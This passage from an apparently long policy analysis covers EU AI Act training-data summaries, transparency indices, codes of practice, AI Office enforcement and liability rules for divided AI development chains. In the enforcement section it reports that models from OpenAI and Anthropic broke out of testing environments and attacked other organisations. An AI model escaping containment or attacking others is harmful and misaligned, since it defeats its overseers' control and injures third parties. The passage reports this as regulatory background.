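The AI Office's template for the summary is a six-page form covering general facts about the model, the sources of its data, and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. Blankvoort and colleagues turned it into 242 checks, including 46 on data collected from websites and 14 on data from users. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade on whether people can find the document, understand it and act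 on it.

In August the typical grade was a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab found the same faults in many of the summaries:

- No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this.
- Most providers said that they had used well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, but not which version.
- Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block.
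- Some wording left it uncertain what the provider had done. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.
- The summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing child abuse images.

The missing version numbers matter most when one organisation collects the data and another trains the model. Anyone can search Common Crawl's monthly archives, so if a model's provider named the archive it used, a newspaper could look up which of its articles were in it. Without that detail, the newspaper can find out what Common Crawl collected but not what the model was trained on.

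Companies that crawl the web themselves also omit the websites from their summaries, and there is no public archive to consult instead.

Many summaries were also hard to find. The Act requires providers to publish them alongside the model, but the lab found several by accident on separate pages. OpenAI had put its summary in a general help article about the AI Act. Some of the 46 missing summaries may therefore exist.

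The grades apply the lab's own reading of the Act, so a C does not mean that the AI Office would find a breach. The lab also cannot check a summary against the training data, so a clear, complete but false summary could get a good grade. Similarly, an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* points out that the stricter duties for systemic-risk models rely on providers' own declarations. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on compute use and evaluation results.

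### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A broader measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. IBM came first, and xAI and Midjourney came last.

The fall is an imperfect measure of how companies' transparency changed. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) explains that seven companies submitted their own reports, while the researchers wrote reports for the other six from the information they could find.

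The index is even weaker evidence of compliance with the AI Act. It covers models such as OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, all of which came out before August 2025, so their providers have until 2027 to publish a summary. All 13 companies also develop their own models, so the index cannot be used to compare their openness with that of companies that adapt other people's models.

A company can publish a lot about its work without publishing the summary the EU requires. IBM came top of the index with its Granite 3.3 model, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for any of four later Granite models.

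### California's training-data statements

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers what an illustrator could learn from one. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so a summary would give the illustrator a lead, such as a dataset's source, but would not show whether their work was used.

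xAI has challenged the law in court. A federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues, and on 18 November 2026 xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision. The court had not published a ruling by 28 November. This is open resistance to a disclosure duty, and it comes from a company that trains its own models.

### Who signed the code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), its enforcement for companies that sign focuses on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they meet them.

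Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists the positions of the best-known developers:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
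| Declined, as of January 2026 | Meta |
| Had not signed | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Signing the code is a poor predictor of whether a company publishes its summaries. Four signatories (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and IBM) account for 28 of the 46 missing summaries. Meta, which declined to sign, has published three summaries and has no model on the missing list. DeepSeek has also published a summary, though a poor one. The lab probably examined more models from Google than from Meta, so this comparison does not show that the code is useless.

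According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software, and other European firms have moved to Chinese open-weight models to save money or to run AI on their own computers. The AI Accountability Lab lists no summary from Alibaba, but it also doesn't list any Qwen model as missing one. If Alibaba has placed these models on the EU market, it owes a summary whether or not it signed the code. For now, companies that build on Qwen have no summary to consult.

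A separate code covers duties to label AI-generated content, such as deepfakes. Those duties began on 2 August 2026, and about 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Meta signed this code, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but China's leading model developers again did not. A statement that a company "signed the EU code" may therefore refer to either code.

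### What the AI Office has done

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office has three enforcement powers that are designed to escalate. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to take specific measures. The Commission can also impose fines, including for failing to answer a request.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mätzler also reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties.

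The requests required some of the most advanced developers to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that these companies had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal enquiries.

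Later action has focused on the security incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI had reported its incident to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission asked both companies for details. It has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk.

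Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The companies could argue that the Act's research exclusions apply because the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this question.

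No publicly known enforcement action has concerned a modified or non-commercial model. The two companies named so far were using their own models. The Commission has not disclosed which companies received the copyright requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, so a fine-tuner or a university could be among them.

The rules also make such cases less likely to surface. The AI Office's power to demand information applies to providers of general-purpose models. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the office's complaint channel for these models accepts only complaints about providers that have placed a model on the EU market. If the university lab's release was not commercial, the app company in the invented chain would have no provider to complain about, even if nobody had documented the model.

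### Why a summary may be missing

The 46 missing summaries could have quite different explanations, some of them innocent.

One summary may cover several models. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it may not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol is a version of Luna, but it plans to treat such models as separate, partly because it believes both pose systemic risks. Google uses a single document for broad families of models, which could explain some of its 14 entries on the list.

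The lab may also have misjudged what the law requires. Four of Google's entries are robotics models, which Google could argue are not general-purpose. The transition period could excuse other models. The lab tried to exclude those that have until 2027 to comply, but Writer announced Palmyra X5 in April 2025, so that model may also have until 2027 unless it reached the EU market after the duty began. Microsoft has already published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, which date from 2023, ahead of that deadline.

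The open-source exemption does not cover the summary, though a small developer might believe that it does.

Most of the 46 entries on the list belong to companies that seem to know the duty exists. Nine companies that have published a summary for at least one model account for 36 entries, and IBM, which signed the code of practice, accounts for another four. Staff at these companies may still misunderstand which models need a summary.

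Refusal is harder to rule out. Some of the copyright requests in August went to companies that had ignored informal enquiries from the regulator, and these companies can hardly claim that they weren't told. But the Commission has not named them, and no company on the lab's list is known to have said that it will not publish. Vague summaries are a more common problem than open refusal. The lab believes that most providers are complying only in form, although some may be protecting trade secrets or trying not to give evidence to people who might sue them.

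These explanations apply to companies that probably have a duty. The list would not include models from a company that arranged its work to avoid having a duty, or from a fine-tuner that stayed below the threshold without knowing it existed.

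## Rules meant to hold a divided chain together

Enforcement can make a provider perform a duty it already has, but it cannot help when dividing the work has left nobody with the duty, or has left it with a company that lacks the information or money to perform it. Legislators and researchers have proposed several rules for those cases, most of them untried in AI.

### Looking through corporate form

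The enacted American frontier laws pool affiliates' revenue, so a large developer cannot look small on paper. California's SB 1047 would also have dealt with companies that arrange their structure so that nobody can collect from them. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a court "shall disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allows, if it concludes that:

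- in developing their corporate structure, the companies "took steps to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability"; and
- as a result, the structure "would frustrate recovery of penalties, damages, or injunctive relief".

The bill's penalty for a first violation that caused death or injury was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $300 million, the penalty could reach $30 million, and a subsidiary with $10 million could pay only a third of it. If the group had set up the subsidiary to avoid liability, a court could have collected the rest from the parent.

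Ordinary company law makes this harder. Liability usually passes between sister companies through their owner rather than directly, as Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* explains. Some states protect corporate separation more strongly. When deciding whether to disregard the separation between two companies, Louisiana's courts used to consider signs of control that are lawful and common among affiliates. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024), they may now disregard it only on grounds that would also apply between a company and an individual. A bill in the Ohio Legislature, which the Senate has passed, would require a government body to prove complete control, a fraud or similarly unlawful act, and a resulting loss.

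The SB 1047 clause would change nothing for the invented chain, because none of its organisations owns another. Even within a corporate group, the clause concerned who pays for a violation, and there is no violation if dividing the work leaves nobody with a duty. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe such a case in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, where a developer barred from training on certain data sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune on them. They suggest placing responsibility on whoever has ultimate economic authority over the development. The case is hypothetical, and they report no company that has done this.

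The main objection to the clause is that a court would have to establish why a group created a subsidiary. A group may do so for tax reasons, to attract investors or to limit its liability, and often for all three. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024 (CalMatters, *SB 1047*, 2024), so no court has had to decide when limiting liability becomes unreasonable. Rules that treat companies under common control together, regardless of motive, are easier to apply.

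### Direct duties on downstream developers

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risks that arise when one organisation modifies another's model:

| Approach | Possible measures | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Registration, documentation, testing, incident reports | A regulator can act directly against a risky modification | Thousands of developers to supervise, some without the information they need |
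| Regulate upstream developers | Testing likely modifications, vetting customers, restricting fine-tuning | Fewer and richer companies to supervise | Often impractical for open weights, and may lead developers to forbid harmless changes |
| Clarify liability law or issue guidance | Reasonable care, voluntary good practice | No larger regulatory regime | Liability comes after the harm, and companies can ignore guidance |

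One proposal recommends starting with guidance and upstream duties, then adding duties for a small group of downstream developers if modified models still cause enough harm. As sketched, those duties would apply to a modifier only if the original model is already regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly or has other reasons to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. The modifier would then have to register with the authorities and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that it has dealt with the risk.

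Compute would be only one of several warning signs, unlike in the EU's one-third rule. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques for improving a model after its original training. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modification causing concrete harm, perhaps because the link is hard to prove.

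The fine-tuning company in the invented chain would probably have no new duties for ordinary training on employment records, but it would have to register if it deliberately removed a regulated model's safeguards. The sketch also leaves a gap when a laboratory's model stays below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and another company's further training takes the finished model above that threshold. A regime limited to systemic-risk models would not cover the second company, because the original model was not a systemic-risk model. Counting the finished model's total compute, as South Korea does, would close this gap.

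A rule that depends on what a company knows favours companies that don't check for problems. If fine-tuning accidentally weakens a model's safeguards, a modifier that runs no safety tests may never have reason to believe anything is wrong. Requiring a short safety test from anyone who sells a modified version of a regulated model would remove that advantage, but it would burden every small modifier.

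### Joint testing and a register of modified models

Hacker and Holweg propose that organisations share the work of testing, an arrangement they call federated compliance. The original developer tests its model on standard benchmarks. The modifier repeats those tests on the modified version, examines any differences, and adds tests for its own product.

Suppose the fine-tuning company tests both models on 1,000 pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's age. If the lab's model ranks the older applicant lower in 30 pairs and the fine-tuned model does so in 210, the employment records are the likely cause. If the figures are 200 and 210, the problem existed before fine-tuning. The comparison cannot show whether the lab's training or the non-profit's data caused a fault that existed before fine-tuning, because finding out would require training the lab's model again on different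 data.

These tests need a copy of the original, so Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models. Storing a copy is practical, since the lab's model would take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a developer deposited no copy, the law could presume that its model caused the fault, though this would require new legislation. The developer could rebut the presumption with documents or by showing evidence in confidence to a neutral third party.

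A second voluntary register would record the main features of modified models. Modifiers' duties would also depend on how much they changed the model, instead of being all of a provider's duties or none. A substantial change would require a risk evaluation before release, while a minor one would require only an internal check and documentation. Small companies could use templates.

A voluntary register is weak because careless modifiers can stay out of it. Many uploaders to Hugging Face already leave the optional field for the parent model blank. The proposed presumption would give original developers a reason to take part but would do little to persuade modifiers.

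*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering datasets as well as AI systems, each to an identified person or organisation, which would put the dataset non-profit on record too. The design is mainly for autonomous AI agents, and the paper lists empirical validation as an open question.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

Of these remedies, only the revised Product Liability Directive is about to take effect across a whole market. It entered into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that a defect in the product caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

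The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and the loss of their data, so it does not help an applicant whom the screening app wrongly rejects. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent loses the customer's money.

Suppose instead that the app company sells a health app built on the same chain, and the app's dosage advice injures a user.

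| Organisation | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| App company | Liable as manufacturer of the app |
| Fine-tuning company | Liable as maker of a component, if a defect in its model made the app defective |
| University lab | The same, unless it supplied free and open-source software outside a commercial activity |
| Dataset non-profit | Probably not liable, because a dataset is hard to class as a component of the app |
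| Integrated firm | Liable as manufacturer of the app |

A European Parliament summary confirms that the makers of defective products and of defective components are both liable. The victim can claim the whole loss from either. If the loss is €300,000 and the app company has only €50,000, the victim can recover the other €250,000 from the fine-tuning company. This eases the judgment-proof problem if at least one liable company has money or insurance. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves, although a small software supplier's contract may prevent the app's manufacturer from recovering money from it.

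The directive handles free software better than the AI Act does. A lab that releases a free model non-commercially is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product is still liable for the product's defects. Victims have one fewer possible defendant but can still claim compensation. This liability also gives the company a reason to test the model before using it.

A party that substantially modifies a product can also be liable as a manufacturer. The text on EUR-Lex defines a substantial modification first by any threshold in product safety law. If there is none, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change or increase the hazard. Neither of these two conditions depends on compute, so even light fine-tuning could meet both.

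The rules on evidence may improve record-keeping. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Hacker and Holweg therefore advise companies to keep thorough documentation. An app company that expects to defend its product in court would want test results from its suppliers, even if the AI Act does not require the suppliers to produce any.

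Whether this happens depends partly on national legislation, and Austria is late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria had consulted on a draft law but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a late country passes its law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

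The most serious objection is that the directive does not cover many harms from AI, including discrimination, defamation and purely financial loss. National law covers some of these, but claimants usually have to prove fault, which Hacker and Holweg expect to be very difficult in a complex chain. Discrimination law is stricter and can make several contributors liable without fault. Hacker and Holweg would exempt the original developer if only a substantially modified version of its model discriminates. Blycha and colleagues note that a US court has allowed a claim that Workday, which sells screening software, acted as an employer's agent. A rejected applicant may therefore be able to sue the vendor as well as the employer.

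The European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants prove their case. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers disagree about reviving such rules, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

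### Duties on dataset builders

None of these rules would require the non-profit in the invented chain to record which websites had opted out when it copied them. A direct duty could require dataset builders to record what only they are in a position to know: their sources, collection dates, opt-outs, filters and checks for illegal material. The lab could then use this record to write its training-data summary and to leave reserved text out of training where the law requires it.

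LAION's later clean-up of its dataset suggests such checks are feasible. Running them before publication would have kept at least the abuse images already known to the authorities out of other people's copies.

However, a non-profit may have no income to pay for compliance and may stop publishing its data as a result. A duty that applied only to datasets passed on to others would also reward secrecy, because it would exempt a firm that collects data for its own use. A rule for anyone who assembles a training dataset above a certain size would treat both alike. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) raise a related concern about the AI Act's rules for suppliers to high-risk systems. They want the AI Office to clarify those suppliers' responsibilities so that companies aren't discouraged from providing important inputs.

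A duty to keep records seems manageable even for a small group. Responsibility for everything that strangers later do with a dataset does not.

### Duties on hosting platforms

The AI Act barely covers the platforms that distribute models, although Meyers and colleagues think they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. Hacker and Holweg propose giving these platforms duties similar to those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The duties would include letting users report harmful models, publishing reports on how the platform responds, and doing some moderation.

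A platform could also require uploaders to state which model theirs was built from and what data it was trained on, and could warn users when a developer finds a fault. If the platform requires accounts, it could send the warning on behalf of a university lab that has no list of its users, but only to those who downloaded the model from that platform.

Compulsory fields would probably reduce the number of blanks, but uploaders could still give false answers. A platform with millions of models cannot check each one by hand, and an uploader who dislikes the rules can use another platform. Automatically comparing weights could catch some false statements about a model's parent, but it could not reveal the training data.

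SB 1047 would have placed duties on another intermediary, the operators of large computing clusters. They would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, keep records of access and be able to shut the work down. These duties suit a small number of very large training runs. The fine-tuning company in the invented chain would have used far too little computing power to trigger them.

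### Terms passed down by contract

Contracts can fill some gaps without new legislation. The app company can make its payments to the fine-tuning company conditional on test results, notice of new versions and help with investigations. Upstream developers can also use licences to forbid modifications that weaken a model's safeguards, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

A promise of this kind binds only the companies that made it. The app company has some leverage over the fine-tuning company because it pays that company, but it has none over a university that gives its model away. Licence terms also get lost, as when uploaders put derivatives of Gemma under permissive licences that left out Google's restrictions.

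Contracts can make matters worse when one side is much stronger, because a large developer can insist that its customers pay for its mistakes. SB 1047 would have voided terms that shifted liability for a violation to another party in exchange for access to the developer's products. Colorado's law also limits such clauses. Contracts are a good way to pass information along the chain, but regulators cannot assume they will leave responsibility with the company best able to prevent harm.

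### Pooled liability

When nobody can tell how much each organisation contributed to a harm, the law could make all of them share the cost. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, considers a chain in which four companies supply the data, train the base model, fine-tune it and deploy it, and offers three American models for dividing the bill:

- Under the Superfund law on toxic sites, every contributor is liable for a share of the clean-up unless it can show otherwise.
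- A tax on each dose of vaccine pays for a compensation fund, which presumes in some cases that the vaccine caused the injury.
- Nuclear operators must all pay into a common insurance pool.

Suppose the four organisations behind the health app start with equal shares of a $1 million loss, or $250,000 each. The lab then uses joint testing to show that its original model does not give the dangerous advice. If this clears both the lab and the non-profit, the other two pay $500,000 each. Each organisation therefore has a reason to keep records, because a contributor that cannot explain its part has to pay a share of the loss.

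A compensation fund can pay victims quickly and without a finding of fault. Hilbert reports that the vaccine fund pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. But if careful and careless companies pay the same levy, the fund gives them little reason to be careful. Hilbert therefore presents such funds as a complement to liability for fault, not a replacement.

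The Superfund model could ruin the non-profit, which earned nothing from the app but might still owe $250,000 if it could not prove its innocence. A levy on revenue would avoid this, because free releases bring in no revenue. Superfund liability also does not solve the problem of corporate form, since the *Bestfoods* ruling that protected parent companies arose under the same law.

American courts can sometimes allow claims against upstream suppliers without a pool. Hilbert cites a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, in which Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied underlying technology while knowing the risks. That reasoning would not easily extend to a university that knew nothing about the product.

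### The cost to small and open developers

Open-source developers have good reason to worry about many of these remedies. A $100,000 safety assessment costs a company with $1 million in revenue 10% of that revenue, but costs a company with $1 billion only 0.01%. If each of the four organisations in the hypothetical chain had to commission its own assessment, they would pay $400,000 in total, while an integrated firm might need only one assessment. The law would then make it cheaper to build the same product inside a single company.

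Williams and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that downstream regulation could drive out start-ups and increase market concentration, and that there may be too few specialists to produce and check safety assessments for everyone. Upstream regulation could also give developers more power over their customers, since a developer that must answer for modifications may forbid them.

The objection is weaker for duties to record and publish facts, as Apertus and Pleias showed with summaries that received good grades. It is also weaker when a small company sells a dangerous product, because a user's injury is no less serious when the seller is small. Hacker and Holweg would simplify compliance for small companies but leave their liability unchanged, which seems the right balance.

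Meyers and colleagues suggest choosing among the remedies by a principle they call value-chain neutrality, which holds that the law should not favour one way of organising development over another unless a more important aim, such as accountability, justifies it. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, but the principle does not obviously favour large companies. It counts against any rule that lets three modifiers avoid a duty that a single modifier would have, or that makes four organisations repeat work that one firm would do once.

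To avoid duplication, Meyers and colleagues would still let the law give one organisation the main responsibility before a product reaches the market. After that, every organisation in the chain would have to share the information that others need to resolve incidents and meet their own obligations. They also propose standard templates, a shared system for reporting incidents across industries, and possibly a way to settle disputes.

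In the invented chain, this would let the app company ask the lab for help after an incident even if the two had no contract. But a duty to share information is of little use if nobody had to create the information. The lab cannot hand over results from tests it never ran, or a list of opt-outs that the non-profit never kept. Neutrality after release therefore depends on basic record-keeping at every earlier stage, whether one organisation does the work or four.
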